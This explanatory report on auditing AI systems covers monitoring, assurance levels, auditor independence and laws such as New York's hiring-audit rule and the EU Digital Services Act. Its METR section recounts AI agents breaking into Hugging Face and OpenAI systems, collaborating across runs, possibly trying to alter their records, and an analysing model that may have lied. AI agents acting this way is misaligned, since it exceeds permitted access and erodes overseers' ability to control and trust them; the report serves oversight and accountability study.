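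Monitoring a system for changes is cheap, but reviewing every change would take a long time. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks with near-tied prompts would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. Charnock and colleagues would give outside evaluators at least 20 working days, even for a minor update. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so this one product line would have needed at least 60 working days of evaluation. If every change required a full review, a company might also put off fixing a dangerous fault. It would be better to let urgent fixes go ahead and review them afterwards, and to repeat only the tests whose results a change could affect. New instructions, for example, are a reason to retest a chatbot's answers but not to re-examine where its training data came from.

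### False alarms from repeated tests

Continuous monitoring also creates more opportunities for error. A weekly test with a 5% false positive rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. An hourly test with the same rate would raise about 438 a year. Auditors who receive that many will soon start to ignore them.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only for much larger deviations. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues required the difference to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. This makes false alarms rare but hides small changes. They also compared each day's answers with those of the day before, so a system that drifted slightly every day might never trigger an alarm. An auditor should therefore also compare the system with the version she audited.

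The betting method of Zhou and colleagues lets an auditor test as often as she likes while keeping the total chance of a false finding below 5%, but it needs adapting for a system that changes. In the example with a required accuracy of 90%, each correct answer multiplies her money by 0.78. After 100 correct answers in a row, her dollar is worth about a hundred-billionth of a dollar, and she would need a long run of wrong answers to recover, even if the latest update had ruined the model. She could start again with a new dollar every quarter, but to keep the total chance of a false finding over the year at 5%, she would have to reach 80 dollars instead of 20 before reporting a breach.

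A company can also raise its reported score by running a test several times and publishing the best result. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. After OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wondered whether the company had rerun evaluations under different conditions to get better results. Two Stanford researchers also complained that the system card omitted the number of questions in an internal test of hallucination, the tendency to make things up. An auditor who relies on a company's own tests should ask for the results and conditions of every run.

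## Independence, levels of assurance and public reporting

A company that can publish the best of several test runs may also be able to publish the best of several audits. Suppose a hiring tool breaches a requirement, and any competent auditor has a 20% chance of missing the breach. If the employer hires one auditor and publishes the result, the tool has a 20% chance of passing. If the employer quietly hires five honest auditors and publishes only a favourable report, the chance rises to 67%, provided the auditors' mistakes are independent.

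### How the terms of an audit affect its findings

A commissioned auditor has a reason to please the auditee, who may hire her again. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Under this system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the change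 in payment alone.

Whoever sets an audit's scope can steer it without influencing the auditor. An employer that suspects its tool disadvantages older applicants can ask the auditor to compare only results for men and women. The report may be accurate and still leave out what applicants most need to know.

Control over publication matters for a similar reason. If companies can withhold bad reports, the published ones make the industry look better than it is. Even a company that publishes every report may have the right to cut passages first, and readers can't tell how important the missing passages were.

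### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level indicates how much confidence readers should have in an audit's conclusion, given how much the auditor checked and how much she took on trust. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the most advanced developers. The level describes the evidence behind the conclusion, so an auditor working at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

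At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They run their own tests on several versions of it, read a limited set of internal documents and ask staff who is responsible for what. They could find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between a policy and the paperwork. They would probably miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and they could not detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

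An AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and read records of past decisions. They also interview staff in several departments to learn whether people follow the written policies. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but the auditors could miss problems in any system or process they did not sample.

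At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years and may examine anything. They review major decisions as the company makes them, and they track its computing power so that they would notice a large undisclosed training run. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

AAL-4 is meant for an auditee that will cheat whenever it can. Several teams work independently of one another, make surprise visits and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

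| Level | What auditors still take on trust | When it would be feasible, as forecast in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Most of what the company tells them | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
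| AAL-4 | That nobody has an unknown method of evasion or an unknown attack on the cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and the forecasts for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues described only AAL-1 as achievable when they wrote. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

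Both recommended levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud. They also allow the company being audited to pay for the audit, since the proposal requires another source of funding only at AAL-3 and above. A company with something serious to hide could therefore get a clean AAL-2 report. Such a report is not evidence that the company is honest, because the auditors assumed that it was.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

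In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms of the investigation, which makes it a good example of what such an arrangement can and can't establish.

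Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It was therefore not a commissioned auditor in the usual sense, but OpenAI still had a great deal of control over its work.

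The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. They covered:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- the sequence of their main actions
- their reasoning
- whether they tried to conceal what they did
- whether they collaborated
- whether the nature of the test contributed.

OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, although similar activity had begun in May and the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

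The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

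OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers have to trust METR on this, but the disclosure is much more useful to them than silent cuts would have been.

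Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They tried to check its work but "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice". Sol overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. Perrigo (2026) calls this reliance a paradox in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. Repeating the analysis with another company's model would be a partial remedy, since its errors might be different.

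METR also tested whether its records were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, it concluded that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 could not support a much stronger claim, because even if METR had traced every message, by the rule of three up to 3% of all relevant messages could still have come from agents outside the dataset.

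The terms supported some conclusions much better than others:

| Possible conclusion | What METR could report | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs worked together | They did, on a large scale | It had the messages and most of the matching transcripts |
| Only two models took part | Probably, but a few agents may have used others | A small part of the activity was missing |
| No agent managed to alter its past records | It found no success but could not rule one out | A successful alteration might leave no trace |
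| The main model would do worse in other circumstances | Nothing | Out of scope, and it could not query the model |
| The behaviour was part of a wider pattern | Nothing | Out of scope |
| OpenAI's remedies will work | Nothing | Out of scope |

METR calls its answers "preliminary" and says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. By the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, the six-day investigation was much shorter than an AAL-1 audit, but its use of unredacted transcripts and long conversations with staff was closer to AAL-2. It had no pass mark because METR was trying to establish what had happened, not whether OpenAI had met a requirement.

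In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The objection is reasonable even if OpenAI acted in good faith. They quote Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, who said that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it received a much more complete dataset. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have read a less accurate report without being able to tell.

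METR had called for a more regular process shortly before the investigation began. It wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What New York's hiring law has produced

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools.

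The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer whose recruiters glance at a score but make up their own minds can decide that its tool isn't covered. It doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

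Employers also have an incentive not to publish. A first violation costs at most $500 and each later one at most $1,500, while publishing a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters did not reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it checked, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

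Complaints were unlikely to work well here because a rejected applicant seldom knows whether software played a part in the decision, let alone whether it should have been audited. A better rule would require every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Regulators could then check a random sample of those statements.

### What the Digital Services Act audits concluded

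The EU's Digital Services Act makes clear who must have an audit, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines by name. Each one pays for an audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months. It also can't audit the company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

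For each legal obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Many of the first reports, published in late 2024, had a negative overall opinion even though the auditors had found the platform compliant with most of its obligations. The overall opinion is almost useless for comparing platforms because it is the same for one that failed on a minor reporting duty and one that failed to address risks to elections, so readers need the conclusions on each obligation.

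A platform that doesn't get a positive opinion has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify rejecting them. It must also publish the audit report, although it may remove confidential information first. These requirements are an advantage over a voluntary audit because the platform can't keep an unfavourable report secret.

Researchers and campaign groups nevertheless found the first reports disappointing. Many of the law's requirements use words such as "reasonable" and "effective", and some auditors judged platforms against definitions the platforms had written themselves. Critics also complained that auditors mostly confirmed that a procedure existed and said little about whether it reduced harm. Some auditors declined to draw conclusions about obligations the Commission was already investigating. This is understandable for a firm worried about contradicting a regulator,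 but readers often cared most about those obligations.

Regulators have not relied on the audits alone. In December 2023, before any of the audit reports existed, the Commission opened the case that led to its fine against X.

### The US position in December 2026

The United States has no comparable federal requirement. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement with four layers of control. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and engage an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing. A committee of independent board members will receive the auditors' reports.

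Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord less flatteringly, as an instruction to companies to "police yourselves".

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan lists the dates they agreed:

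| What each company agreed to do | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance | January 2027 |

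The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor hired in December may not know exactly what she has agreed to check, because the company may still be writing its minimum standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that these standards are "internal", so there could be six different sets. Under the accord, auditors also check whether controls operate as intended, but a weak control can pass that test if it does what its designers intended. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

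The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would set up two kinds of outside check with different objectives.

The first applies to large frontier developers. Each would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an annual independent audit of its compliance, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, so a company could not pass the audit by promising very little.

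The second applies only to very large developers. According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess whether a company's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risks. This is much harder than checking compliance, because the verifier has to judge the framework itself. PolicyRisk reports that the verifiers would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules and that a federal watchdog would monitor whether there were enough verifiers.

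OpenAI supports the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and a duty to keep records as events happen. METR's experience supports the point about records, since an auditor who arrives after an incident can work only with what the company saved. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators had to estimate the times, and they checked their method against exact times for only 20 actions.

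### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over publication

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, alongside its staff, instead of testing its products from outside. METR's visits to OpenAI were a brief example, and under an AAL-3 audit the arrangement would last for years.

The main advantage of embedding an evaluator is that she can ask about what she doesn't understand. After its first visit, METR went back with questions about how OpenAI had put together the transcripts, identified gaps in the dataset and eventually received a better one. An outsider with a fixed set of files might never have learned that they were incomplete.

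The disadvantage is that evaluators who need to be invited back may become too accommodating. METR acknowledges this pressure, writing that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of entry would remove much of this pressure, because developers could not then deny access to an evaluator who had written a critical report.

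People disagree most about who should control the final text. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, such as unfixed security weaknesses. But a company that can remove any non-public information could also use that power to remove embarrassing information. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access to evidence that the National Transportation Safety Board has to wreckage and records when it investigates US plane crashes.

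Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This seems a sensible compromise if the contract lists in advance what the company may remove, and if the auditor can say publicly how much the company removed and whether she objected. Without these conditions, the only people who know what was removed may be those with the strongest reason not to disclose it.

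### Whether audits lend false credibility

Some critics think a weak audit can be worse than none, because it reassures people without good reason. Goodman and Trehu (2022) call this "audit washing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate their environmental record. A common example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. In January 2021, it publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair, but the audit had covered only ready-made tests for people early in their careers. The same concern applies to the New York auditor that declared tools had "passed" despite missing data on most applicants.

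The accord could have this effect too, because many people will hear that an AI company has an independent safety auditor and few will learn that the company wrote the standards. But that is a reason to state an audit's scope and assurance level prominently, not to abandon audits. The Digital Services Act reports disappointed many readers, yet they put criticisms on the public record that platforms would probably not have published themselves.

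One remedy, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, is an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. This would help buyers avoid incompetent auditors, but it would not change the incentives of competent ones. Strict entry rules could also leave too few auditors to meet demand. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialist subcontractors, so that no single firm needs every skill.

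An overseer of auditors would deal more directly with incentives. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It inspects the work of financial auditors and can penalise them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. An overseer should repeat some of the auditors' work as well as read their reports. The New York comptroller found the city's mistakes by re-examining the same companies, and the researchers in Gujarat also relied on repeat measurements.

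The third proposal is to stop the auditee from choosing and paying its auditor. Companies could pay into a common fund, and the overseer could assign auditors at random from an accredited list. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging, but a pollution reading is much easier to repeat than a judgment about a model's dangerous abilities. Random assignment could also give a company an auditor who doesn't understand its technology, though the overseer could reduce that risk by drawing only from auditors with the relevant specialty. Where the auditee still pays, it could at least be required to disclose every auditor it engaged and every report it received, so that it couldn't hire five auditors and publish only the most favorable report.

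None of these reforms would help uncommissioned auditors, who often work without a company's consent and may break its terms of service. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on political advertising from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal "safe harbour" for good-faith research and auditing, on the condition that it follows established good practice. Without that condition, someone could steal user data and call it an audit. A safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, but they would also need a right to keep their accounts, since a company can end most outside audits by blocking the auditor.
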